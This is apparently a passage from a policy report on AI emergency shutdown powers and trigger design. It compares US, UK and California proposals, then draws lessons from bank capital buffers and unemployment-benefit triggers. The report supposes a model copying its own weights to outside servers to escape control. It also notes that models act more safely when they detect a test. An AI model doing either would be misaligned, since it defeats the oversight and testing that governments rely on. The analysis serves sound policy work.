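The amendment also defines superintelligence, listing three abilities joined by "and": compromising national security autonomously, escaping human oversight and upending international stability. ControlAI thinks this could be the first legal definition of the term. It would make an awkward trigger because a system would need all three abilities. One that could evade its operators and cripple the electricity grid might not qualify if it could not also upend international stability. Because the definition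 refers to what a system can do, a minister could act before the harm happens, but would need evidence of an ability that nobody has yet seen the system use.

### California's return to the shutdown

In 2024 the California Legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training a covered model. A full shutdown included stopping the training. The bill gave no official direct power to order a shutdown, so it created a duty to be ready but no standby power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the most expensive models, whether or not they were used in risky settings, and might give the public a false sense of security.

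SB 1047 was better than the AI Kill Switch Act in one respect, because it clearly covered models before release. This matters because the July agents were still being tested. A developer that must be able to stop a training run also has to build its controls before it releases a product.

Newsom has since changed his position. In September 2026 he signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which cites AI agents that worked together to defeat security measures and apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products. Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026) reports that the order revived the kill switch Newsom had vetoed.

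California published a report called *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* on 18 November. Four outside experts advised on it, including Gillian Hadfield, who studies legal systems for AI at Johns Hopkins University, and Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) gives the main recommendations. Under these recommendations, the state would set minimum safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified plans for containing their models and shutting them down, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

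The word "verified" makes this a stronger readiness duty than the federal one, since somebody other than the company would presumably have to confirm that the plan works. California has also begun to create the profession needed to do this, through two laws Newsom signed in September that set up a framework for organizations that assess AI models and a state registry of AI auditors. If an emergency order depended on their findings, the evidence would come from people who already knew the model, and officials would not have to judge a stranger's jailbreak report in an afternoon.

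The most unusual recommendation is a power to cap recursive self-improvement, the governor's office's term for a model that designs the next one "without human input". A cap would limit how a company does its research before a dangerous model exists, whereas an emergency shutdown deals with a finished model that has become dangerous.

A limit based on the phrase "without human input" would be easy to evade. A laboratory could let AI agents choose the experiments, write the code and train the next model while one researcher approves their work once a week. That approval would be human input, but hardly enough to control the result. A workable cap needs something an inspector can measure, such as how much computing power AI agents may use on model development before a qualified person reviews their work. Companies would look for ways around that too, but an auditor could examine the records.

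The official summary of the recommendation refers to a power to cap, but Charlie Bullock, quoted in Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), welcomed "a ban on recursive self-improvement". A ban that applied from the start would be an ordinary prohibition, whereas a cap that officials may impose, raise or remove is a standby power and would need a trigger. The trigger could be a finding by independent evaluators that AI is speeding up a company's research beyond the company's ability to test the resulting models.

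If California alone imposed a cap, a company with research offices in several states could move the restricted work elsewhere. Agents can also run experiments on computers almost anywhere. A federal cap would therefore work much better. Newsom has urged Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as a minimum.

For now the report only makes recommendations. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January 2027, has promised to move quickly on legislation. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing AI companies, urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers instead of waiting.

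### A power to block training

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wants the government to intervene before a model exists. In September 2026 he proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies and coordinated checkpoints as models became more capable. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the plan the same day. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he outlined legislation that would include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

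The waiting period would be an automatic rule, because it starts whether or not an official sees a danger, while the power to block training would be a standby power. Blocking a training run before it starts is less disruptive than a shutdown in one way, since no customers lose a service they rely on. The developer would still have to pay for the chips and staff it had set aside.

The evidence would be harder to judge than for a finished model, because testers cannot examine a model before it is trained. Officials would have to rely on the developer's plans, the previous model's behavior and estimates of how much the new run would add. Such estimates can be badly wrong in either direction. Evaluators inside the company would help, because they could see early results, test the partly trained model and ask to stop the run.

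Perez objects that proposals to slow development leave open how to stop a system already running. He is right that slowing development cannot replace the power to stop a system. But Amodei's approach fills a gap in the AI Kill Switch Act, which is weakest on models not yet released, so a legislature could adopt both.

### What existing law leaves out

Perez's survey of forty AI governance instruments provides a useful standard for judging these proposals. Only seven of the forty contain binding requirements to stop. The instruments that mention stopping tend to describe a device. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", and a Korean law provides for an "emergency shutdown" of information services. Perez also found that rules on restarting are missing, and that no instrument fully explains how the people involved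 should coordinate a stop and what evidence they must preserve.

The AI Kill Switch Act would improve the preservation of evidence, since it requires the company to keep the weights and telemetry. It only partly addresses coordination. The company must warn its users, and the Secretary must consider backup systems when writing the rules, but no one has to arrange a safe order in which dependent services switch over. The draft has no rules for resuming operation.

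Perez recommends a duty to maintain the ability to stop an agentic system at every point where someone could halt it. He also wants an emergency power over computing infrastructure and guaranteed access to the evidence for public authorities and independent evaluators. In his incident data, the main thing missing for agentic systems was the technical means to stop them, so readiness duties may matter at least as much as the power to issue orders.

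The table compares the four current proposals. A dash means that the proposer's summary does not settle the point.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | UK amendment | California report | Amodei's outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | One of four kinds of incident has occurred outside structured testing | An AI security or operational emergency | An emergency involving a dangerous model; for the cap, a risk of catastrophic harm from self-improvement | Training that poses too great a risk |
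| Activator | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other officials | Secretary of State | State of California | US government |
| Measures | Stop, restrict or shut down a system | Shut down data centers | Shut down a model; cap self-improvement | Block training |
| Review | Petition to the Secretary; federal appeals court | — | — | — |
| Expiry | None | — | — | — |
| Readiness duties | Ability to shut down; incident reports within 15 days | — | Verified containment plans; independent testing; incident reports | Risk assessments; outside testing; evaluators inside companies |
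| Status | In a House committee | More than ten supporters in Parliament | Recommendations; new governor promises action in January | Outline for legislation |

All four powers could fail to stop a model that escapes its developer's control. Suppose a model nearly finished with training in San Francisco copies its own weights to rented servers in Virginia and runs there. Amodei's power could have prevented this only if somebody had foreseen the risk. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, unauthorized access to the weights could count as a loss of control, but the order would go to the developer, which no longer controls the copy. California could give the developer a similar order, with the same problem, and the British minister has no authority in Virginia. The quickest way to stop the copy would be to order the company that owns the servers to shut it down, but neither the federal government nor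 California would clearly gain the power to do that.

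## Deciding when to switch a power on

Most current AI proposals specify who could order a shutdown, but not what that person would need to know first. California's report would let the state act in an "emergency". The SAFE AI Act, which three members of the House of Representatives outlined on 19 November 2026, would let federal officials stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. According to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, both phrases are standards of judgment rather than measurements, so whoever holds the power would have to decide under pressure with whatever evidence was available.

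A drafter could put a number in the trigger instead, but numerical triggers have their own flaws. Bank regulators have used a numerical guide since 2010, and their experience is probably the best evidence on how officials behave when an indicator signals that they should act.

### Three kinds of trigger

An automatic rule needs no decision by an official. For example, a law might extend unemployment benefits once the jobless rate passes a set figure. The typical error is to act on a number that no longer indicates what the drafters thought it did.

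Free judgment lets officials act whenever they believe the legal condition holds. They can act too soon or too late, but people who hold such a power often wait too long. Perez describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston in February 2026. His shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Those riders needed neither permission nor expertise, and a minister about to switch off a product used by millions has much better reasons to hesitate. But the June order against Anthropic shows that a determined government can act within a day on evidence that outsiders find thin.

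Guided discretion combines the two. As the ECB (2019) describes it, policymakers start from a guide based on risk indicators and then apply discretion, using other data and qualitative assessments. This lets officials overrule an indicator they disagree with, but it also lets them put off a decision by repeatedly asking for more data, because another quarter's figures would almost always be of some use.

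### What bank regulators learned

Banks fund their lending partly with borrowed money, such as deposits, and partly with capital, which comes from shareholders and can absorb losses. The countercyclical capital buffer is extra capital that regulators require in a credit boom and release in a crisis, so that banks can take losses and still lend. The Basel Committee, an international group of bank regulators, introduced it after the financial crisis of 2007–09.

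The formula is in the Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010). A regulator adds up the debts of households and non-financial companies, divides the total by GDP, and compares this ratio with its long-term trend. The difference, in percentage points, is the credit-to-GDP gap, G. The guide then gives a buffer as a percentage of the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky loans count for more than safe ones:

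- 0 if G is 2 or less
- 2.5% × (G − 2) / 8 if G is between 2 and 10
- 2.5% if G is 10 or more

A gap of 6 therefore gives 1.25%, which is €1.25 billion for a bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets.

The committee chose the two thresholds by looking at past crises. Banks get up to a year to raise new capital, so the gap had to cross the lower threshold two or three years before a crisis and stay below it in normal times. The formula would have worked well on British data before the financial crisis. The gap passed 2 in the third quarter of 2004, three years before the crisis began, and reached 10 in the third quarter of 2006.

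The formula would have worked badly once the crisis came. By early 2009 the British gap had risen to 23.8 points because debt was still growing while GDP fell, so an automatic rule would have kept the buffer at its maximum just when banks needed to use it. The formula also misses some crises. In the year before Germany's 2007 banking crisis, credit there was about 11 points below its trend, because the trouble came from the banks' exposures abroad. In the late 1990s, the formula would have required extra capital in Germany, although no full crisis followed, only severe strain in the banking system a few years later.

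For these reasons the committee made the formula a guide and left the decision to regulators. They must calculate and publish the gap, but may set a buffer different from the formula's if they publicly explain why. The Basel Committee's *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026), the current version of the guidance, keeps this arrangement. *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* argues that the gap is a robust single indicator across many countries and crises, but concedes that many criticisms of it have merit.

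In practice, three-quarters of the committee's members had never used their discretion to raise the buffer above zero before the pandemic, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Different Approaches to Implementing a Countercyclical Capital Buffer* (2020). When the pandemic arrived in March 2020, only eight of 27 member jurisdictions had a buffer in force or had announced one. Six of them released it completely, one reduced it and one left it unchanged. The pandemic figures come from *Early lessons from the Covid-19 pandemic on the Basel reforms*, a review published by the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the committee. About half of the regulators who answered a survey in late 2020 thought that buffers had been too low.

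Keeping the buffer at zero was not always a mistake, because credit growth was modest in many countries after the financial crisis. But the Reserve Bank of Australia notes that where zero is normal, raising the buffer can signal that a crisis is coming, which would make any regulator hesitate. A technology minister would have a worse version of this problem, because the public, the company's investors and its competitors would take even a mild order against a frontier model as a sign that the government thinks the model is dangerous.

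### Whether releasing the buffer helped

Most studies find that releasing the buffer supported lending, though they disagree about how much. *The impact of the countercyclical capital buffer on credit* (Bedayo and Galán, 2024), which covers 170 banks in 25 EU countries, found that the release raised lending growth by up to 0.65 percentage points for about three quarters at the banks with the least spare capital. *Countercyclical capital buffers and credit supply* (Dursun-de Neef and colleagues, 2023) puts the relative increase in the average European bank's lending at about 5.6 percentage points. *The Effects of COVID-19 Support Measures on Bank Lending* (Wong, Ho and colleagues) found strong evidence that the release in Hong Kong eased the limits thin capital had placed on lending.

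The BIS review is more cautious. Banks that benefited from a release lent more in some versions of its analysis, but the effect was not significant in others. Governments were also guaranteeing loans and paying out cash at the time, and most regulators said they could not isolate the buffer's effect.

The same review also covers other buffers, which banks may run down without waiting for an announcement if they accept limits on dividends. Only two of 232 banks drew on these buffers at any point between late 2019 and mid-2020, and one of those was already doing so before the pandemic. This was a weak test because most banks had plenty of spare capital, but many banks and investors also said that banks would avoid using their buffers because no bank wants to look weaker than its rivals. A formal release largely avoids this problem because it applies to every bank at once.

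An AI developer that suspects its model is unsafe has a similar reason to wait, since it would lose customers to competitors if it withdrew the model and they kept theirs on the market. If a public finding applied to every comparable model, a cautious developer would lose fewer customers. This is an argument for basing triggers on a dangerous ability or type of conduct rather than on one company.

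### Why the buffer is now positive in normal times

Many regulators have since stopped relying on the indicator to decide when to start. They require a "positive neutral" buffer, which banks hold even when risks look ordinary. The Basel Committee's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024) reports that by November 2024 at least 17 jurisdictions had adopted this approach or were introducing it, at rates from 0.5% to 2%. Finadium's *ECB and ESRB urge “positive neutral” approach to countercyclical capital buffers* reports a later count of 17 in the European Economic Area alone. In July 2026 the ECB asked national authorities to keep existing buffers in place so that the buffers would be available if conditions worsened.

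The regulators' two main reasons were that they could not be sure of spotting a build-up of risk in time and that some shocks have nothing to do with credit. The Bank of England cut its buffer after the Brexit referendum in 2016 and again in the pandemic, and the credit gap could not have predicted either shock. The change also seems to have done little harm. Bedayo and Galán found that building up the buffer reduced lending only briefly, and only at the banks with the least spare capital.

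Britain's emergency planners made a similar mistake when they correctly expected a pandemic but prepared for the wrong one. Pandemic influenza topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet the preparations did not allow for a virus that people without symptoms could spread (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026, *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*).

A badly drafted trigger can prevent this kind of repair. Where the law let regulators raise the buffer only when credit growth was excessive, they could not easily require one in normal times. Hong Kong had to amend its legislation in 2023 to remove the condition. An AI statute that could be triggered only by AI help with biological weapons would be just as hard to use against agents that escape from a test.

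A readiness duty is the AI policy counterpart of a positive neutral buffer. If developers must always keep logs, admit outside testers and be able to shut a model down, an official who misses the early signs can still use those measures.

### What could serve as an AI indicator

**Incidents** are the most obvious trigger, and the AI Kill Switch Act depends on them. They require no forecasting, because the harm or escape has already happened. For the same reason, the trigger always comes too late to prevent the first incident, and finding the source can take further days, as it did in July.

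Incidents do not reliably lead anyone to act, either. Perez had two language models independently code 1,213 cases of AI harm and found that in roughly 80% of them nobody stopped the system. Counting incidents also has a problem similar to the one with GDP in the credit gap. If reports double in a year when AI use triples, each use has become safer, but a trigger based on the raw count would go off.

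Reports of near misses would give officials more evidence to act on before anyone is hurt. An updated federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would broaden incident reporting and introduce civil penalties for near misses. If companies are penalized for having near misses rather than for hiding them, they have a good reason not to look for them.

**Measured capabilities** can give a much earlier warning. Testers check, for example, whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen or break into a well-defended network. But a test shows only what the testers got the model to do, and someone with more time or a better prompt may get it to do more, as the researchers at Amazon did with Fable.

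Models may also behave differently in tests than in real use, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that they increasingly distinguish between the two. If a model acts more safely whenever it detects a test, the results will make it look safer than it is, and repeating the test will not correct the error. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, examine the model's internal activity or check records of how it behaves with real customers. None of these methods fully solves the problem, but customer records at least cover situations that nobody set up as a test.

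People can disagree about the threshold even when the test is accurate. Mengesha and colleagues point out that developers' published thresholds differ substantially and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm that a model has crossed one. They add that disputes of this kind have blocked joint action in climate negotiations. A statute can set the threshold, but a company can still dispute whether a model has crossed it.

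**Training compute**, the number of operations used to train a model, is comparatively easy to measure, and a regulator can learn it before the model is finished. But it is a weak indicator of when a model becomes dangerous. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power, as DeepSeek did, and they can improve a finished model by giving it better tools or more time to work on each problem. Measuring training compute also would not have helped anyone anticipate the July break-in, in which many agents worked together. Compute is therefore a poor basis for deciding when to give companies orders, though it is a good one for deciding which companies a law should cover.

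**The share of AI research that AI does** is meant to warn of recursive self-improvement, but it can be misleading when it is high. Suppose AI takes over a share s of the work, measured by how long it would take people, and does its part instantly. People still have to do the rest, so research can speed up by a factor of at most 1 / (1 − s). This limit is 2 at a share of 50%, 10 at 90%, and 100 at 99%. If the share rose from 90% to 99%, a regulator would see an increase of only nine percentage points, but the limit would rise tenfold.

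Companies could also lower the reported share with token human approvals, the same loophole that would weaken California's proposed cap. It would be better to measure how fast research is advancing, as METR tried to do at Anthropic, but a regulator would need legal access to evidence that companies keep from the public. A fast pace is dangerous only when models improve faster than anyone can test them, so the regulator would have to measure the speed of testing too.

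### Why most alarms would be false

Even a good indicator will mostly raise false alarms if the danger is rare. Suppose a frontier model is dangerous in one month out of 100, and a monthly test catches 90% of the dangerous months but raises a false alarm in 5% of the safe ones. Over 1,000 months, 10 are dangerous and the test catches 9 of them. It also flags about 50 of the 990 safe months. So about 9 of the 59 alarms, or roughly 15%, are correct.

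A minister who suspended the model after every alarm would do so about seven times in ten years, and about six of those suspensions would be mistakes. If the government ran the same test every month on twenty models, it would get about one false alarm a month.

These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The answer depends heavily on how common the danger is:

| Months in which the model is dangerous | Chance that an alarm is right |
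|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% |
| 1 in 10 | 67% |

People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same alarm. David Sacks and Katie Moussouris may have done so in June, although they also disagreed about the facts.

Reducing false alarms improves a test's credibility far more than catching more real dangers does. If the test in the example caught 99% of dangerous months instead of 90%, an alarm would be right 17% of the time. If it still caught 90% but wrongly flagged only 1% of safe months instead of 5%, an alarm would be right 48% of the time. The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to require stronger evidence, but that usually means missing more real dangers.

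A second test is often a better solution. If another team uses a different, equally accurate method whose errors are unrelated to the first team's, a model that fails both tests is dangerous about 77% of the time. However, requiring a model to fail both tests catches only 81% of dangerous months. It is also a strong assumption that the errors are unrelated, because a model that recognizes one team's test will probably recognize the other's. The second check should therefore use a different kind of evidence, such as records of real use.

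Even if an alarm has only a 15% chance of being right, the danger is about fifteen times as likely as it was before the test, and a minister should act if the possible harm is large enough. If p is the chance that the alarm is right, an action is worth taking when the harm it would prevent exceeds what it would cost if the alarm were false, multiplied by (1 − p) / p. That factor is about 5.5 after one alarm, when p is 15%, and about 0.3 after two, when p is 77%. An order that would cost $1 billion if the alarm were false has to prevent at least $5.5 billion of harm after one alarm, but only $300 million after two.

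### Matching the measure to the evidence

The arithmetic favors cheap measures after a weak alarm and drastic ones only after strong evidence. The invented Model Suspension Act has a single measure, suspension, so its minister must choose between doing that and doing nothing. A statute with several stages might look like this, with the percentages taken from the example above:

| Evidence | Chance of danger | What the official may order |
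|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 0.1% | Nothing beyond the permanent readiness duties |
| One alarm | 15% | Preserve logs, admit outside testers, delay publication of the weights |
| A second alarm from a different kind of evidence | 77% | Suspend the dangerous function, or the whole model if that fails |
| Agents seen attacking outside computers | Close to certain | Stop those agents at once |

The order to delay publication belongs in the early stage, although it sounds severe. Publication cannot be undone if the danger is real, and a two-week delay does the developer little harm if the alarm is false.

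Officials could also take the early steps before agreeing on how likely the danger is. Mengesha and colleagues rated government capabilities against a range of AI crises, then ranked them under different attitudes to risk. Mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under almost every approach. The exception was an approach that counted only measures that decisively stop a crisis, under which the ability to contain a deployed model scored highest. The pilot covered just 13 of 65 capabilities, and the researchers treat the ranking as tentative, but the pattern makes sense because coordination rarely does harm but also rarely ends a crisis by itself.

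The European Union has put stages like these into law. The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, passed in 2024 after countries closed borders and competed for masks during the pandemic, has applied since 29 May 2026. In ordinary times, officials plan and train for crises. If a threat could grow into an emergency within six months, the Council of member states can activate a vigilance mode, in which authorities monitor supplies of critical goods and services. In emergency mode, the Commission can also ask companies to provide information and to prioritize orders for crisis-relevant goods. Each activation lasts up to six months, and the Council can extend it.

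The Council has discretion over when to activate emergency mode. It must consider listed factors, such as how important the disrupted sector is to the economy, but there is no numerical threshold at which it has to act. It can also activate emergency mode without first using vigilance mode. An AI statute would need the same option, because a government that had to complete each stage in turn could still be arranging tests while AI agents were breaking into computers.

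Staging has drawbacks. The early measures warn a developer that harsher ones may follow, and a reckless developer could respond by publishing its weights first. The order to delay publication therefore has to take effect along with the warning. The second test also takes time, and capabilities are doubling every few months by METR's measure, so the test should have a deadline. A statute could give the testers 72 hours and let the minister decide on the existing evidence if they have not finished.

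Bank regulators announce an increase in the capital buffer up to a year ahead but let a reduction take effect immediately, because banks need relief urgently in a crisis. In an AI emergency, the restriction is urgent, and lifting it can usually wait a few days for a retest. Drafters who borrow from the banking rules should therefore copy the guide and the duty to explain but reverse the notice periods.

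The duty to explain should also apply to inaction. A minister who decides to do nothing after independent testers raise an alarm should have to give reasons, confidentially if publishing them would help an attacker. Otherwise guided discretion may work in AI as it did in banking before 2020, when officials read the guide and left the setting at zero.

### The trigger that the EU gave up

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that its own decision should trigger a set of ordinary AI rules. The AI Act's duties for many high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to begin in August 2026, but the technical standards that would help companies comply were late. Under the proposal, part of the Digital Omnibus package, the duties would begin six months after the Commission decided that adequate standards or guidance were available, or twelve months after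 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. If no decision came in time, they would begin anyway on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

Parliament and the Council removed the Commission's decision and kept the two dates. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

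Lawmakers chose fixed dates mainly for legal certainty. A company that has to document a recruitment system, test it and perhaps redesign it needs to know when to hire people and book assessors. Under the proposal, it would have known only the latest possible date, and the duties could have started earlier, with six months' notice. Lawmakers gave up fairly little by fixing the dates, because they match the proposal's final deadlines and a Commission decision could only have brought the duties forward. The public lost at most some months of earlier protection, and only if the standards had been ready early, which was unlikely given their history.

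The trigger also created an incentive to delay the standards. Companies help write European technical standards, so some firms that would have gained from a later start could have influenced when the standards were finished. The final deadlines would have limited the delay, but a date in the statute removes the incentive.

However, a fixed date is an automatic rule, and the EU's first one failed. Legislators chose August 2026 two years in advance, the standards were late, and nobody could move the date without another law. If the standards are late again, the EU will have to pass another law or enforce duties that companies do not know how to meet.

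A fixed start date is still better for duties that are permanent and take months to prepare for, since their start does not depend on an emergency. Under this approach, the Model Suspension Act would set a date in the statute for the annual shutdown drills and leave the suspension orders to guided discretion.

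## Standby support for workers who lose jobs

Since 1970 the United States has had a program, Extended Benefits, that pays unemployed people for longer when a state's unemployment figures pass a set threshold. Like a standby power, it can lie dormant for years, but it starts automatically, and the Labor Department only checks the figures and announces the result. Its record is probably the best evidence on whether a legislature can enact income support in advance and have it start when a statistic reaches a set level.

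Ordinary unemployment insurance is the first support for workers who lose their jobs. Each state runs its own program, and most pay for up to 26 weeks. The average payment was about $475 a week in early 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance* (2026). Workers who use up those weeks can draw Extended Benefits at the same rate for up to 13 more weeks, or 20 when unemployment is very high. The state and the federal government split the cost of Extended Benefits equally. Economists call this kind of program an automatic stabilizer because more money reaches households in a slump without a new law.

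### How Extended Benefits start and stop

The trigger that applies in every state uses the insured unemployment rate, the share of insured workers who are claiming regular benefits. A state must pay Extended Benefits when this rate, averaged over 13 weeks, is at least 5% and at least 120% of its average for the same weeks in the two previous years. States may add a trigger that requires a rate of at least 6% but no comparison with earlier years.

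States may also adopt a trigger based on the total unemployment rate, which comes from a monthly household survey and counts people who are looking for work whether or not they claim benefits. The trigger is met when the three-month average is at least 6.5% and at least 110% of its level in the same months of either of the two previous years. If the average is at least 8% and meets the same comparison with earlier years, claimants get 20 weeks of benefits instead of 13.

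Each trigger switches off when the rate falls below its threshold or is no longer far enough above its level in earlier years. The program ends when none of the triggers the state uses is still on. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Extended Benefit Periods*, it must run for at least 13 weeks once it starts and stay off for at least 13 weeks once it stops. When it ends, payments stop immediately for everyone, including claimants who have received only two of their 13 weeks of payments.

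The comparison with earlier years, known as the look-back, has a flaw. A state whose unemployment rate stays at 12% for three years fails the test, because its current rate must be at least 110% of the earlier rate.

### California, 2009 to 2012

In California, both triggers went wrong in one recession. Bell, Hedin and colleagues report in *Why Extended UI Benefits were Turned Off Prematurely* (2021) that Extended Benefits began there in March 2009, when the total unemployment rate was 9.7%, high enough for the full 20 weeks, and ended in May 2012, when the rate was 10.9%.

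The look-back caused this. A rate of 10.9% passes only if the rate was about 9.9% or lower in the same months of at least one comparison year. By 2012 California had no such year left, even though Congress had already let states compare with three earlier years instead of two.

The insured unemployment rate should have been a backstop, but it was only 3.89%, well short of the required 6%. Since 1980 it has excluded anyone on an extension, so workers who move from regular to extended benefits drop out of the count while still unemployed. Including them would have raised the rate to 7.56%, and Bell and colleagues calculate that the program would then have lasted until about September. Instead, nearly 100,000 Californians lost their payments in May.

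The longer a slump lasts, the more people move onto extensions, and the more likely the program is to shut off, because the insured unemployment rate that triggers it doesn't count them. In Minnesota that rate fell to 4.80% in late 2020, just under the threshold, and Extended Benefits stopped on 19 December. The rate including people on extensions was 7.41% and rising.

### How often the triggers failed

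During the pandemic, every state except South Dakota switched on Extended Benefits. But Bell and colleagues count 33 states and territories where the benefits ended too early. More than 300,000 people there were on the program before it ended. Congress's temporary programs later covered some of them, so probably fewer were left without benefits.

The triggers have been less reliable at starting the program in slower recessions. In 1994 a federal advisory council found that fewer unemployed people were claiming regular benefits, which held down the insured unemployment rate and made the program less likely to start when workers needed it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Extending Unemployment Compensation Benefits During Recessions* (2014), the council wanted a trigger set at a total unemployment rate of 6.5% with no look-back, because it thought the look-back made the program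 start late and end early. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Extended Benefit Triggers* found that total-rate triggers reach substantially more of the people who run out of regular benefits.

Even so, only ten states had the total-rate trigger before the pandemic. Thirteen adopted it temporarily while the federal government was paying the whole cost and let it lapse when that funding ended. States that have to pay half the cost have a reason to prefer a trigger that seldom activates.

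Congress has filled the gap with temporary extensions, passing nine since 1958, seven of them after it created Extended Benefits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Fundamentals of Unemployment Compensation* (2026). The help often came late. The 1991 program became law eight months after a recession had ended, and the 2008 program became law seven months after one had begun. The 2008 program also lapsed five times. When temporary programs lapsed in December 2020, Congress renewed them within days, but the lapse left about 185,000 Californians unable to claim until March.

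When a $600 weekly supplement to unemployment benefits expired in summer 2020, President Trump used a disaster-relief law to replace part of it, with up to $44 billion in grants. This was another case of an official adapting a power written for a different purpose.

Congress could tailor the temporary laws to the emergency, which was a large advantage. Extended Benefits exclude most self-employed and gig workers, but a special pandemic program paid $131.8 billion to people whom ordinary insurance did not cover. An automatic program is therefore better as a minimum that arrives on time than as a replacement for new laws.

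### Better triggers

Some of the repairs are simple. The U.S. Senate's *UI Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025* (2025), a bill to rewrite the program, would turn benefits on when a state's total unemployment rate, averaged over three months, reaches 5.5%, with no look-back in that clause. It would also end the compulsory 13 weeks off, according to a summary from Senator Bennet's office (2025).

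The Economic Policy Institute's *Proposed tiers of extended benefits and economic benchmarks* would lengthen unemployment benefits in tiers as the unemployment rate rises further above its previous low. Its best idea is to end a tier only if unemployment has fallen and the share of people of prime working age with a job has risen, because unemployment also falls when people give up looking for work.

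In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed a rule for sending government payments to households, whether or not anyone in them had lost a job. The Sahm rule triggers when the three-month average of the national unemployment rate is at least 0.5 percentage points above the lowest such average of the previous twelve months. The first round of payments would cost about 0.7% of GDP. Because the rule is based on the change in unemployment rather than its level, it triggers early in a recession, when unemployment may still look low. It also triggered in the summer of 2024 without a recession, partly because more people had started looking for work.

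### What OpenAI and Anthropic propose

OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, from April 2026, comes closest to a standby program for AI. It proposes first getting existing programs to work properly, then defining extra support that expands "when AI-driven disruption exceeds defined thresholds". The support would include cash, training and wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take a worse job. Quartz reports that the support would need no new law each time it expanded and would wind down as the labor market recovered.

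OpenAI's summary does not specify the indicators or the thresholds, which is where Extended Benefits went wrong. The company also wants to shift taxes from labor toward capital, but does not tie that shift to a trigger. Its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

Axios judged in *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026) that many of the proposals would become viable only if AI caused enough disruption to reshape American politics. If that is true of the safety net, it would come too late to work as a standby program, which Congress has to pass before the disruption.

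Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) sorted other people's ideas by how severe the disruption might be, without quantifying the severity. One was a fund for workers displaced by automation, which would start at about $700 million a year and grow or shrink with the scale of displacement. Another was a tax on computing power or on tokens, the small units of text that models produce. Anthropic said these were not necessarily its own positions.

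In June 2026 Anthropic added numerical triggers based mainly on the unemployment rate, with tiers at about 5%, about 10%, and above any historical peak (Anthropic, 2026). The rate at the time was 4.3% (Fortune, 2026). At 10%, the company favors longer unemployment benefits and monthly payments to people who have exhausted theirs. It would also support rules that slow how quickly firms displace workers, provided the rules apply to every firm. For the highest tier, it lists possible taxes on capital gains, consumption and AI use, but does not yet endorse any of them.

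Most of this plan covers what Congress should enact once a tier arrives, so workers would still have to wait for legislation. The clear exception is Anthropic's suggestion that Congress consider making Extended Benefits start automatically and uniformly in every state.

Ioana Marinescu, an economist who advises Anthropic, suggests a way to avoid the wait in *Resilient by Design* (2025). Alongside insurance for workers displaced by AI, the government would pay everyone a small cash benefit, financed by a tax on the digital sector, and could raise it if jobs became scarce. The payment would already be running when job losses rose, like the positive neutral buffer in banking. This matters because many states took months to deliver the pandemic extensions on their old computer systems.

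Solon and Gramm, in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, object that such safety nets have failed before and could idle millions of workers. Evidence from past recessions mostly contradicts them. The Congressional Research Service says benefits discourage job search relatively little, and Anthropic cites studies of the last two recessions with similar findings. But many of the jobs lost in those recessions came back. If AI permanently eliminates an occupation, long-lasting benefits might keep people waiting for work that will not return. Anthropic accepts that some of its measures for the lower tiers could make a permanent change worse.

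### California's order

California Governor Newsom signed *Executive Order N-6-26* on 21 May 2026. The order gave state agencies 90 days to review the research on early warning signals and to launch a dashboard of AI's effects on employment, built from unemployment insurance data. It gave them 180 days, until 17 November, to review the support available to displaced workers and recommend changes to the state's law on layoff notices. Twice a year until the end of 2027, the employment department must summarize what businesses report about technology's role in their hiring and staffing decisions.

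The order provides no payments, contains no benefit that starts at a threshold, and states that it creates no enforceable rights. It could still supply the data needed for a later trigger.

| Instrument | What would start it | What it is now |
|---|---|---|
| Extended Benefits | State unemployment figures | Automatic program, in law |
| Senate bill | State unemployment of 5.5% | Proposed automatic program |
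| Sahm rule payments | A half-point rise in national unemployment | Proposed automatic program |
| OpenAI's adaptive safety net | Unspecified thresholds | Outline of an automatic program |
| Anthropic's tiers | Mostly new laws, at about 5%, 10% and above | Plan for legislators, with one automatic part |
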